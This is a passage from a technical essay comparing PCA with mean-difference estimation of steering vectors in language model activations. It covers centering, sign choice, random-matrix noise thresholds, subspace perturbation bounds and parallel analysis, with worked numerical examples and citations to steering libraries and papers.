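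Centered PCA can still find the behavior direction if the behavior's strength varies enough between pairs. Suppose Dᵢ = aᵢδ + ηᵢ, where the strength aᵢ has mean 1 and variance v and is unrelated to the noise ηᵢ. The centered matrix then contains the term vδδᵀ. If δ = (6, 0) and ηᵢ has covariance diag(1, 25), the variance is 1 + 36v along the first axis and 25 along the second. The first is larger only when v is greater than two thirds, which means the strength's standard deviation must be more than about 82% of its mean.

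### The order of subtraction

Standard software, such as scikit-learn's *PCA*, centers its input, so whether centering removes δ depends on the order in which the researcher subtracts the activations within each pair.

Suppose a share p of the differences runs from "without" to "with" and the rest run the other way. Reversing a difference leaves DDᵀ unchanged, but the average difference becomes (2p − 1)δ. Centering then gives

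Σ + δδᵀ − (2p − 1)²δδᵀ = Σ + 4p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

The last term is zero if all pairs have the same order, δδᵀ if half are reversed, and 0.36δδᵀ if 90% have the same order.

The alternating signs in *Representation Engineering* make p equal to one half, but the reversal has to happen before PCA. The PCA class in Floyed (2024), *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, adapted from that project's code, subtracts the mean and runs scikit-learn's PCA without reordering its input. If a user always put the text with the behavior first, subtracting the mean would remove δ.

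Randomizing the order within each pair works nearly as well as alternating it. With n randomly ordered pairs, centering removes on average 1/n of δδᵀ. With five pairs, however, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all have the same order, in which case centering removes δ entirely.

*Two bugs in repeng*, by the practitioner bamdad, describes this failure in repeng, an open-source library for making steering vectors. To build a vector for one concept, bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative prompt across a list of baseline words. Every difference had the form h₊ − h₋ᵢ, so centering removed h₊. At every layer, the resulting direction had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative prompts alone. Its split-half agreement was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the mean difference.

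bamdad limits the claim to data with a constant positive prompt. The loss of the mean is more general, since centering removes it from any differences taken in a constant order. When the positive texts vary too, however, the remaining variation may include differences in the strength of the behavior, and the component can still be useful.

### Published variants and what they compute

A method's name is a poor guide to whether it keeps the mean difference. EasySteer, a steering library by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), offers two versions called "Center PCA" and "Diff PCA". Center PCA subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations, which turns the pair into Dᵢ/2 and −Dᵢ/2. These vectors average to zero, so centering them changes nothing, and their covariance is (Σ + δδᵀ)/4. Center PCA therefore gives the same components as uncentered PCA of the differences, and it keeps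 the mean difference. Diff PCA applies PCA directly to the differences, so it removes the mean difference if the PCA routine centers its input.

The steering-vectors package uses the mean difference by default and accepts PCA as an alternative, according to its *Advanced usage*. The script *train with library*, which uses the package, explains that the PCA option stacks the differences with their negatives. This stacking also keeps δ.

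Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, place one difference in each row of a matrix and apply either PCA, which centers the matrix, or singular value decomposition (SVD) without centering. Their third method is K-means clustering, which gives the mean difference when there is only one cluster.

All three methods found directions that controlled refusals of harmful requests. Centered PCA's success suggests that the differences varied along a usable refusal direction. Each pair combined a harmful prompt with a harmless one, rather than two versions of the same request, so this variation would make sense if some requests trigger refusal much more strongly than others.

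PCA of pooled activations ignores the pairing. It combines the activations from both classes into one set and subtracts their overall average. When the classes are the same size, that average lies halfway between the class averages, so centering keeps the difference δ between them. The covariance is then Σ_w + δδᵀ/4, where Σ_w is the average within-class covariance.

PCA of pooled activations keeps the variation in topic and wording that subtraction within pairs would remove, which makes δ harder to detect. Suppose the two texts in a pair have a correlation of 0.9 in every coordinate. Then Σ is a fifth of Σ_w, so Σ_w = diag(5, 125) in the two-dimensional example. Pooled PCA would return the first axis only if δ were longer than 21.9, compared with 4.9 for uncentered PCA of the differences.

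Random pairing loses the same advantage. For concepts such as truthfulness or utility, *Representation Engineering* by default pairs texts at random, without using labels. If the two classes are equally common, half of these pairs contain two texts of the same class, and their differences contain no δ. The covariance of the differences is 2Σ_w + δδᵀ/2, twice that of the pooled activations, so PCA gives the same first component for both. Scaling the differences before PCA can change this. Zou and colleagues nevertheless found that random pairs often gave satisfactory results. They ask the model directly how much of the concept a text contains, which may make δ unusually large.

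| Input to PCA or SVD | Matrix with unlimited data | Is δ included? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in a constant order, centered (repeng's `pca_diff`, the PCA of Wang and colleagues) | Σ | No |
| Differences with every other sign reversed (*Representation Engineering*, for behaviors) | Σ + δδᵀ | Yes |
| Differences and their negatives (the steering-vectors package) | Σ + δδᵀ | Yes |
| Activations minus the midpoint of their pair (EasySteer's Center PCA) | (Σ + δδᵀ)/4 | Yes |
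| Differences without centering (the SVD of Wang and colleagues) | Σ + δδᵀ | Yes |
| Differences between random texts (*Representation Engineering*, for concepts) | 2Σ_w + δδᵀ/2 | Yes, but shared content remains |
| Pooled activations | Σ_w + δδᵀ/4 | Yes, but shared content remains |

### Fixing the sign

PCA does not determine the sign of w, because w and −w have the same variance, and a researcher who picks the wrong sign will steer the model away from the intended behavior. Xu and colleagues compare the average scores of texts with and without the behavior, and reverse w if the average is lower for texts with the behavior. The difference between these averages is w·D̄, so the mean difference determines the sign under this rule.

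The code from Floyed instead counts the pairs in which the text with the behavior has the higher score, and chooses the sign that makes this count larger. The two rules can disagree when a few pairs have extreme scores. If the count is close to half the pairs, the sign is practically arbitrary and the component probably does not track the behavior, as with the second axis in the two-dimensional example.

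Setting the sign takes few labels when the direction orders pairs accurately. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, *Representation Engineering* used 25 labeled examples in one setting and five in another to choose both the sign and the layer. A majority vote over five labeled pairs gives the correct sign 94% of the time if the direction orders 80% of pairs correctly, but only 68% of the time if it orders 60% correctly.

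### The argument for the mean

Im and Li argue that the mean difference is the better choice for steering. In their ideal case, where every pair differs by exactly δ, the mean recovers δ, but PCA of the differences is undefined because they have no variance. PCA is undefined here only if the differences are centered and the pairs are all in the same order. Without centering, the second-moment matrix of the differences is δδᵀ, and its first component lies along δ. Reversing half of the differences gives the same line even with centering, so the ideal case does not count against PCA as *Representation Engineering* applies it to behaviors.

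Their theorem does not need the constant shift. It states that the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance between h₋ + v, the steered activation, and h₊, the activation of the matching text with the behavior. In the notation used here, that distance is

E‖D − v‖² = tr(Σ) + ‖δ − v‖²,

which is smallest when v = δ. The result covers any distribution of pairs with finite means, but it concerns distance between activations and not the model's output. A model may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and hardly at all to a large change in another.

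Uncentered PCA minimizes a similar distance, except that each pair can have its own multiple of w. In the example with δ = (4, 0), the average squared length of D is 42. Moving each pair by its own best amount reduces this to 25 along the first axis and 17 along the second, so PCA returns the second. If every pair has to move by the same amount, moving along the second axis can't reduce the 42, while moving by the mean difference reduces it to 26. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, which favors the mean difference.

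Im and Li also tested the methods on seven behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, using multiple-choice questions. When they added the mean difference, the answer that matched the behavior had an average probability of 62 to 88%, depending on the behavior. When they added the direction from PCA of the differences, it was 36 to 64%. For refusal, the probability was 23% when they subtracted the mean difference and 88% when they added it, compared with 63% when they subtracted the PCA direction and 64% when they added it. Their plot for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) shows the two classes separating in a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA direction.

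Differences in vector length may explain part of the gap. Each principal component was scaled to length 1 and multiplied by at most 3, but the mean difference was left at its natural length. If the mean difference was much longer than 3, the PCA vectors moved the activations a shorter distance, as well as in a different direction.

The answer letters probably explain the poor direction. Let γ be the change in the activation when the answer is A instead of B. Each paired difference then contains δ + γ or δ − γ, depending on which letter goes with the behavior. If the letters are balanced, γ cancels out of the mean but adds γγᵀ to the matrix in both versions of PCA. A letter effect stronger than the behavior's effect could then become the first component.

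The answer letters cannot fully explain PCA's poor results, because PCA also did poorly on open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated the answers on a ten-point scale. Ratings were 0.22 to 2.66 points higher when Im and Li added the mean difference than when they subtracted it. For PCA of the differences, the gain was never more than 0.14 points. The PCA vector again had length 1, so this comparison also has the problem of unequal lengths.

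PCA sometimes outperforms the mean difference. Xu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B toward truthful answers and measured multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA. Accuracy was 50.6% without steering, 56.8% with the mean difference and 62.7% with PCA. In the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, the mean difference was slightly ahead, at 60.1% against 59.2% for PCA. They list the method only as "PCA", so it is unclear whether they subtracted the mean first.

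### What PCA can show about a behavior

A mean difference cannot show that a behavior takes more than one form. Suppose two kinds of refusal are equally common, and one shifts the activations by (6, 4.9) and the other by (6, −4.9), with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The mean is (6, 0), the part that both kinds share. The covariance around it is about diag(1, 25), the same as before, but the second axis now separates the two kinds of refusal. If the two shifts are exact opposites, the mean is zero and only PCA can find the line they lie on.

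Centered PCA suits this purpose because it finds variation around the mean, and the researcher can compute the mean separately. The covariance matrix alone cannot distinguish two kinds of refusal from irrelevant noise. The scores along the second axis can help, since the two kinds would form clusters near 4.9 and −4.9, while normally distributed noise would form a single bell curve. Differences in answer letter or topic can also produce two clusters, so the researcher still has to read the texts in each cluster.

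A few averages can miss much of the variation between languages. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) uses two methods on mathematics problems in eleven languages. One method averages the activations for each language and finds the main directions of variation among the eleven averages. This gives at most ten directions. The other method, DIFFPCA, extends the midpoint method from pairs to groups of eleven. For each problem, it subtracts the average activation across all translations from each translation's activation, scales the results to equal length and applies PCA.

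In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, ten DIFFPCA components captured 47.9% of the squared length of the differences between translations of new problems. A hundred components captured 74.0%, compared with 2.8% for a hundred random directions. Much of the variation between translations therefore lies outside the directions that eleven averages could provide.

This variation also reflects differences in wording and tokenization, which translation changes along with the language. PCA of unlabeled activations captured much of it too. At the middle layers where the subspaces captured least, unlabeled PCA captured more than the language averages in two of the four models, but DIFFPCA captured more than unlabeled PCA in all four. The components did not contain all the information about language in the activations. After Punglia and colleagues removed either kind of subspace, newly trained classifiers still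 identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy.

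## How sampling noise creates extra components

With unlimited pairs, uncentered PCA would recover δ in the running example. With 200 pairs, the sample variance differs between directions by chance, often by far more than a weak behavior would make it differ. PCA returns up to 200 components in decreasing order of variance, and its output does not show which of them are noise.

### Components of pure noise

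Suppose δ is zero, so every paired difference consists of 4,096 independent numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The true variance is then 1 in every direction, so there is no true first component. The eigenvalue of a sample component is the average squared score of the pairs along it. The sample matrix has 4,096 eigenvalues, which add up to about 4,096, the total variance. But the 200 differences span only 200 dimensions, so 3,896 of the eigenvalues are exactly zero. The other 200 must therefore average about 4,096/200, or 20.5, the dimension ratio c.

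If the 200 vectors were perpendicular and equally long, all 200 eigenvalues would be 20.5. The cosines between the vectors are typically only about 0.016 in size, but there are 19,900 of them, and some combinations of vectors partly align by chance. The first component is the direction in which this alignment is strongest.

The Marchenko–Pastur law says how far the eigenvalues spread. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, state it for d and n growing together at a fixed ratio c. For noise of variance 1, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the range from

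(1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)²,

and the largest one converges to the upper end, the noise edge. If the noise has variance s², both ends are multiplied by s². In the running example √c is 4.53, so the eigenvalues run from 12.4 to 30.5.

The law describes a limit, but it is already accurate for 200 pairs. The largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates near the edge on a scale of n^(−2/3), following the Tracy–Widom distribution (Johnstone and Paul, 2018, *PCA in High Dimensions*). Here its average is about 30.3 and its standard deviation about 0.2, so almost every sample of pure noise would have a first component with about thirty times the true variance.

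The next eigenvalues fall slowly, reaching about 28.4 at the tenth. The first ten components account for about 7% of the sample's variance, although any ten directions account for only 0.24% of the true variance. Scores along the first component have a standard deviation of 5.5 on the pairs that produced it and 1 on new pairs. A researcher who reads the texts with the highest and lowest scores may well see a theme, but a second sample of 200 pairs would give an unrelated first component.

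The spreading also affects data whose true eigenvalues differ. In an example from Johnstone and Paul, the true eigenvalues are equally spaced between 5 and 25, while the sample eigenvalues range from less than 1 to more than 50. The large eigenvalues come out too large and the small ones too small. The small ones cause the most trouble for linear discriminant analysis, which inverts the covariance matrix.

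### When a real component becomes visible

The spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone proposed, adds a few real components to equal noise. With one real component along a unit vector u, the covariance matrix is

Σ = I + ℓuuᵀ.

The variance is 1 + ℓ along u and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so ℓ is the component's excess variance. In paired differences, the component could come from a behavior whose strength varies between pairs, or from a nuisance variable such as the answer letter.

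Baik and Silverstein proved that the component affects the largest sample eigenvalue only if

ℓ > √c.

Above this threshold, the largest eigenvalue converges to (1 + ℓ)(1 + c/ℓ), which is beyond the noise edge. At or below it, the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge, as it would if the component didn't exist. Their proof covers any ratio c and does not require normally distributed data. They write the threshold as 1 + √c because they measure the component's total variance, 1 + ℓ, instead of its excess variance, ℓ.

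The change at the threshold is often called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), they worked out how the largest eigenvalue fluctuates on either side of the threshold for complex-valued normal data with c at most 1, and conjectured that real-valued data have the same threshold.

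The direction of the component changes at the same point, as Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, showed for normally distributed data. Above the threshold, the squared cosine between the first sample component and u converges to

cos² = (1 − c/ℓ²) / (1 + c/ℓ).

Below this threshold, the cosine converges to zero. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* credits this limit to Johnstone and Lu and notes that the estimate converges to the true direction only if c is zero. Adding pairs therefore helps only if their number grows faster than the number of dimensions.

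A direction with ℓ = 6 has seven times the variance of any other. With 200 pairs, ℓ exceeds the threshold of 4.53, but the sample eigenvalue is 7 × (1 + 20.5/6) = 30.9, barely above the noise edge of 30.5. Its standard deviation across sets of pairs is roughly 0.5, so it would not stand out reliably. The estimated direction also has a cosine of only 0.31 with the true one.

| Pairs | c | Threshold for ℓ | Noise edge | Sample eigenvalue for ℓ = 6 | Cosine with the true direction |
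|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.0 | 6.40 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 0 |
| 200 | 20.5 | 4.53 | 30.5 | 30.9 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 8.2 | 2.86 | 14.9 | 16.6 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 2.05 | 1.43 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 0.84 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8.2 | 0.91 |

More pairs improve the estimate mainly by lowering the noise edge. As the number of pairs grows from 200 to 2,000, the edge falls from 30.5 to 5.9, and the component's eigenvalue falls toward its true value of 7. The cosine between the estimated and true components reaches 0.9 at about 3,500 pairs. At 4,096 pairs, which equals the number of dimensions, the eigenvalue is still 17% too large.

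In Baik and Silverstein's simulations, finite samples followed these limits closely. With 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the theory predicts sample eigenvalues of 6 and 6.67 for components with total variances of 3 and 4. Normally distributed data gave 5.85 and 6.40, and data made up only of 1s and −1s gave 6.01 and 6.73. The formula puts the noise edge at 5.83, so the weaker component would have been hard to tell from noise in the normally distributed data.

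Li, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Few-Round Distributed Principal Component Analysis*, study data split across K machines with n observations each. A component is detectable in the pooled data if ℓ exceeds √(c/K), but on a single machine only if ℓ exceeds √c. Running PCA on each machine and combining the results can therefore miss a real component that PCA of the pooled data would find. They observed this gap in two of ten benchmark data sets.

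Split-half agreement has the same problem. Each half of the running example has 100 pairs and a threshold of 6.4, so PCA would miss a component with ℓ = 6 in both halves. Agreement would be near zero even though the full sample gives a cosine of 0.31. The Spearman–Brown formula also underestimates PCA's accuracy when ℓ is moderately above the threshold. For ℓ = 9, the expected agreement is 0.09, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 0.40, but the full sample's accuracy is 0.48.

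The threshold also limits what centered PCA can recover. After centering, the excess variance ℓ along the behavior direction is v‖δ‖², where v is the variance of the behavior's strength across pairs, with the mean strength scaled to 1. If δ has length 10 and there are 200 pairs, ℓ exceeds the threshold of 4.53 only when the standard deviation of the strength is more than 21% of its mean. At 30%, ℓ is 9 and the centered PCA estimate has a cosine of 0.48 with δ, compared with about 0.91 for the mean difference from the same pairs.

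### The same shift estimated by PCA and by the mean difference

Uncentered PCA keeps δ, so it can be compared with the mean difference on equal terms. The theorem for this case comes from Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. They consider a matrix of independent normal noise plus a fixed matrix of low rank. Stacking the paired differences as rows gives such a matrix, because every row contains the same δ plus its own noise. Translated into the notation used here, their result is the formula for the spiked model with ℓ = ‖δ‖²:

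- Mean difference: cos² = 1 / (1 + c/‖δ‖²)
- Uncentered PCA: cos² = (1 − c/‖δ‖⁴) / (1 + c/‖δ‖²), or zero if ‖δ‖² is below √c

The first formula is the error law for equal noise. The PCA formula has the same denominator, so PCA does worse only because of the factor 1 − c/‖δ‖⁴. With 200 pairs, this factor is close to 1 when δ is long and falls to zero when δ has length 2.13.

| Length of δ | Cosine, mean difference | Cosine, uncentered PCA |
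|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.911 | 0.910 |

When δ has length 2, PCA on 200 pairs carries no information about δ in the limit. PCA would need more than 256 pairs to pass the threshold, and about 500 to match the cosine of 0.40 that the mean difference reaches with 200. When δ has length 1, the threshold is 4,096 pairs, and the mean difference already has a cosine of 0.71 with that many.

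The mean difference does better because it uses the sign of each pair, which records which of the two texts shows the behavior. Both estimates are weighted sums of the paired differences. The mean difference gives every pair the same weight, while uncentered PCA chooses the weights, positive or negative, that make the sum as long as possible for a fixed total of squared weights. Uncentered PCA therefore has to estimate 200 weights from the data to estimate δ.

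When δ has length 2, these weights mostly fit the noise. Suppose the squared weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the squared length of the sum, divided by n, is about ‖δ‖² + c, or 24.5. Other weights reach about 30.5 from chance alignments alone, so PCA selects them. When δ has length 10, equal weights give 120.5, far more than the 30.5 that noise alone can produce. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also give a limit for the weights. The weights PCA finds have a cosine of 0.99 with equal weights when δ has length 10, but only 0.82 when it has length 3.

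The zero in the table is a limiting value, and the transition is more gradual in real samples. Johnstone and Paul explain that it spans a range of excess variances whose width shrinks only as n^(−1/3). With 200 pairs, a δ of length 2 is close enough to the threshold that the first component would probably contain a small part of the signal, but it would still be a much worse estimate than the mean difference.

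Even when δ is strong, noise fills the remaining components. When δ has length 10, the first eigenvalue is about 122 and the second is about 30, which is at the noise edge. A researcher who keeps five uncentered components gets one good estimate of δ and four directions that another set of pairs would not reproduce. In this example, the mean difference contains everything we can learn about the behavior from these pairs, so it would be a mistake to call the span of the five components a behavior subspace.

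### The eigenvalue gap

The limits above assume a particular kind of noise. A more general bound comes from the mathematicians Chandler Davis and William Kahan, who announced results of this kind in *Some new bounds on perturbation of subspaces* (Davis and Kahan, 1969). It applies to any error in the covariance matrix, whatever its cause. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easy to apply. If θ is the angle between the j-th sample component and the j-th true one, then

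sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gap.

Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix, and ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest difference between sample variance and true variance along any direction. The gap is the distance from the component's true eigenvalue to the nearest other true eigenvalue. Earlier versions measured the gap partly with sample eigenvalues, which are unknown before data collection.

The gap matters because PCA ranks directions by variance. In a two-dimensional example adapted from Yu and colleagues, the true variances are 3 and 1, so the gap is 2. Sampling error can lower the first to just under 2 and raise the second to exactly 2, which reverses their order. The first sample component is then perpendicular to the first true one, and the bound on the sine of the angle between them is just above 1, the largest value a sine can take. With a gap of 0.02, errors of about 0.01 could reverse the order.

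For the component with ℓ = 6, the gap is 6. With 200 pairs, noise alone makes the sample variance differ from the true one by up to 29.5, so the Davis–Kahan bound on the sine of the angle is at least 9.8. A sine can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't constrain the angle. With 4,096 pairs, the bound is still at least 1, although the actual sine is about 0.41. The bound holds for the worst-case error of a given size, and random errors are rarely the worst case, so an uninformative bound isn't evidence that a direction is wrong.

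*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) uses the Davis–Kahan theorem to support its claim that the directions it finds for detecting a language model's first reasoning error are stable. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that adds the squared mean difference to the covariance of the error states and subtracts a multiple of the covariance of the correct states. Noise in both covariance estimates can obscure the mean difference, so the theorem helps only if the gap between eigenvalues is large compared with that noise.

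#### Accurate subspaces with inaccurate components

Two real components with similar variances are hard to tell apart, even when both are easy to distinguish from noise. Suppose their true variances are 110 and 100 and the true correlation between their scores is zero. With 200 pairs, the sample correlation is typically about 0.07 in magnitude. If the sample variances equaled the true ones, that correlation would rotate both components by 28°. The sample variances also have standard errors of about 10%, so the two components could easily swap order. Neither the rotation nor the swap changes the plane that the components span.

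For the first k components together, Yu and colleagues bound the combined size of the sines of the principal angles by

2√k ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

where λₖ is the k-th true eigenvalue. Only the gap after the last component counts. In the example, the gap between the two components is 10, while the gap between the plane and noise of variance 1 is 99. If the two variances were exactly equal, the individual components would not even be defined, but the plane would be.

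In *SuperPCA*, Haas, Meier and colleagues (2026) simulate data with three components. They fix the strengths of the first and third at 75 and 25, and raise the second from 25 to 75. As the second approaches the first in strength, the first sample component moves rapidly away from the true first component, but the true first component still lies almost entirely within the span of the first two sample components.

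They also prove a bound for this situation. The sine of the angle between a true direction u and the span of the first r sample components is at most

√[(λ̂₁ − q) / (λ̂₁ − λ̂ᵣ₊₁)],

where the λ̂s are sample eigenvalues and q is the average squared score along u. Including more components lowers λ̂ᵣ₊₁ and so tightens the bound. It can also be much sharper than Davis–Kahan for a single strong component. With ℓ = 100 and 200 pairs, it gives 0.48 for a sine that is really about 0.41, while the Davis–Kahan bound exceeds 1.

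Extra components help much less when the signal is weak. For ℓ = 6 and 200 pairs, λ̂₁ is about 30.9, q is about 7, and the tenth noise eigenvalue is above 28. The noise eigenvalues are so close together that the bound stays above 1 even with ten components. A larger subspace can capture two real components that have mixed with each other, but a component that has mostly mixed with noise is spread over too many directions for this to work.

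If the second component of one half of the sample has a cosine of 0.2 with the second component of the other, the components may be noise, or they may be two real components whose order differs between the halves. Comparing components one by one cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers should measure the principal angles between the two subspaces instead.

One recent guarantee applies directly to PCA of paired differences at a finite sample size. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, use pairs that share the content relevant to a task and differ in something irrelevant, such as a bird photographed against two backgrounds. They apply uncentered PCA to the differences and remove the leading components before training a classifier. With noise variance 1, the part of their bound that comes from misestimating the subspace is, up to a constant and a small term for the confidence level,

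(1/√g + 1/g)√c + c/g,

where g is the excess variance of the weakest real component. For a single constant shift, g is ‖δ‖². The expression is 0.70 when δ has length 10 and 8.5 when it has length 2. The unspecified constant prevents reading these as angles, but they show how quickly the guarantee weakens for a short δ. Once n exceeds d, the error falls roughly as 1/√n.

### Noise that differs between directions

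Real activations have much more variance in some directions than in others, so the number of dimensions alone is a poor measure of how hard PCA's task is. Statisticians often use the effective rank instead:

r = tr(Σ) / λ₁,

the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is 4,096 for equal noise in 4,096 dimensions, 500 for equal noise confined to 500 of them, and about 2 if one direction holds half of the variance. For normally distributed data, the typical error ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is proportional, up to a constant, to λ₁ times the larger of √(r/n) and r/n. The nominal dimension d does not appear. Among the finite-sample results that Haas and colleagues review, Koltchinskii and Lounici's bounds similarly depend on the total variance and the eigenvalue gap.

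A low effective rank can still leave PCA worse off than the mean difference. Suppose the noise in the running example has the same total variance, 4,096, but is confined to 500 dimensions that include δ, with a variance of 8.19 in each. This is closer to the 500 to 800 dimensions in which the outputs of single Llama layers cluster. The accuracy of the mean difference hardly changes, because the error law depends only on the total. PCA does change, because its problem is now the equal-noise problem with c = 2.5 and larger noise:

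| | Noise in 4,096 dimensions | Noise in 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance per dimension | 1 | 8.19 |
| Largest noise eigenvalue | 30.5 | 54.6 |
| Shortest δ that PCA can detect | 2.13 | 3.60 |
| Cosine for δ of length 3, mean difference | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cosine for δ of length 3, uncentered PCA | 0.48 | 0 |

When the noise is concentrated in fewer dimensions, the paired differences align more strongly by chance, and PCA tends to pick out these alignments. If the noise is spread evenly over k dimensions, uncentered PCA needs more than R²/k pairs to give any information about δ, where R is the ratio of total noise variance to ‖δ‖² in the error law. If the noise is spread unevenly over many dimensions, replacing k with tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²) gives an approximate threshold.

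The weakest Yoruba sentiment direction Said and colleagues measured had an R of about 270. If its noise were spread evenly over 500 dimensions, PCA would need more than 146 pairs, over twice the 60 that gave the mean difference an estimated accuracy of 0.43. For the English directions, whose R was at most 11, one pair would exceed the threshold, and sampling noise would give little reason to prefer either estimator.

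Unequal noise matters less for strong components. Li and colleagues, citing Wang and Fan, note that noise affects these components through its average variance. *The statistics and mathematics of high dimension low sample size* reports that accuracy depends on the number of dimensions divided by the product of sample size and component variance. For strong components, PCA follows the same error law as the mean difference, which is why the two were almost equal at length 10.

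A single dominant noise direction causes a different problem. Suppose one direction perpendicular to δ holds half of the total noise variance, 2,048, and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining dimensions. PCA estimates the dominant direction with a cosine above 0.99 from 200 pairs, and estimates from split halves would agree almost perfectly. But this direction is unrelated to the behavior, and a δ of length 10 appears only in the second uncentered component. The effective rank of 2 correctly indicates that the first component is easy to estimate, but it is a poor guide to the smaller components because the general error bound is proportional to the largest variance.

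Unequal noise also makes it risky to treat every eigenvalue above the Marchenko–Pastur edge as signal. In the example with 500 noisy dimensions, assuming equal noise in all 4,096 would put the edge at 30.5. More than 40 of the 200 eigenvalues would lie above it, although none reflects a real component. Deciding how many components to keep therefore requires a noise model that matches the data.

Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, applies the edge to neural network activations in two ways. One method compresses a network by keeping only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the edge, then retrains the network to match its earlier outputs. This removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, a small language model, and average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8%. The retained directions were therefore sufficient after retraining, but some of them could still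 reflect unequal noise, and some discarded directions could have mattered before retraining.

Ettori's other method detects hallucinations from the eigenvalues of activations in a sliding window of tokens, and reaches an AUROC of 0.89 on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Consecutive tokens share most of their context, so their activations are far from independent, and the Marchenko–Pastur law does not describe the eigenvalues that noise would produce in such a window. The eigenvalues can still be useful inputs to a detector that learns from labeled examples. Ettori also applies the threshold 1 + √c to excess variance, although it is the threshold for total variance. In the running example, this would raise the threshold from 4.53 to 5.53 and classify a component with ℓ = 5 as undetectable.

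## Deciding how many components to keep

PCA of 200 paired differences returns up to 200 components, whereas two classes give only one difference between averages. The researcher therefore has to choose the number of components to keep, k, by a test or a guess. The right k also depends on the purpose. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, point out that the best k for reconstructing a signal can be much smaller than the true number of components, since a badly estimated component can add more error than signal.

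### Comparing eigenvalues with the noise edge

The oldest rules use only the eigenvalues. A scree plot shows them in decreasing order, and the researcher keeps the components before the curve flattens. Kaiser's rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, the average eigenvalue when every coordinate has variance 1. This rule fails when there are more dimensions than pairs. In the running example, every nonzero eigenvalue of pure noise is above 12, so Kaiser's rule would keep all of those components.

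The noise edge, 30.5 in the running example, is a much better threshold. When δ has length 10, only the first uncentered eigenvalue, about 122, exceeds it, so a researcher would correctly keep one component. Dobriban and Owen compute the edge from the variance of each coordinate, which allows for some coordinates being noisier than others. They also suggest requiring an eigenvalue to exceed what uncorrelated noise would produce by a margin, such as 5%.

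Their calculation still assumes that the noise is uncorrelated between coordinates, which is not true of activations. In the earlier example with noise in only 500 dimensions, more than 40 noise eigenvalues lie above the equal-noise edge. Measuring each coordinate's variance doesn't help if those 500 dimensions lie at random angles to the coordinate axes, because every coordinate has a variance of about 1 and the computed edge stays at 30.5.

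A component can also pass the edge and still be a poor estimate, like the earlier one with excess variance ℓ = 6. One of Dobriban and Owen's methods therefore uses a higher threshold and keeps a component only if doing so improves the estimate of the signal.

### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis replaces the formula for the edge with scrambled copies of the data. Horn proposed it in 1965 using simulated noise, and most researchers now use a later version that shuffles the real data. Applied to paired differences, the version that Dobriban and Owen describe works as follows:

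1. Put the paired differences in a matrix with one row per pair and one column per coordinate, and subtract each column's average.
2. Shuffle every column separately, so that the coordinates of one pair end up scattered across many rows.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, and repeat the shuffling to get 19 sets of eigenvalues.
4. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalue of every shuffled copy.
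5. Compare the second eigenvalue with the second ones from the copies, and continue until a component fails.

Shuffling keeps the values within each coordinate but destroys the correlations between coordinates, and a component consists of such correlations.

The sign-flip test for the mean difference can't do this job, because reversing whole pairs leaves the uncentered matrix, and therefore every eigenvalue, unchanged.

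The centering in step 1 also matters because shuffling a column doesn't change its average, so without centering the shuffled copies would still contain the whole mean difference. In the running example, their first eigenvalue would also be about 122, and the test would reject a component that has a cosine of 0.91 with δ. A researcher who wants to test uncentered components can reverse a random half of the pairs before shuffling, or can test the mean difference with the sign-flip test, then center the data and use parallel analysis to look for further components.

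*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that parallel analysis keeps components clearly above the noise and drops those clearly below it. The theorem covers data with far more dimensions than examples. It requires each component to involve many coordinates and the noise to be independent between coordinates. It doesn't establish whether parallel analysis keeps components close to the noise level.

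One strong component can hide weaker ones, which Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. In the earlier example, one nuisance direction holds half of the total noise variance, and the remaining noise has variance 0.5 per dimension and an edge of 15.3. Shuffling spreads the nuisance variance over all the coordinates, so the shuffled copies have variance 1 per coordinate and an edge near 30.5. A second component would therefore need an excess variance of about 19.5 to be kept, although 2.3 would be enough to put it above the actual noise. Dobriban and Owen counter this by estimating each accepted component, subtracting it from the data and recomputing the threshold.

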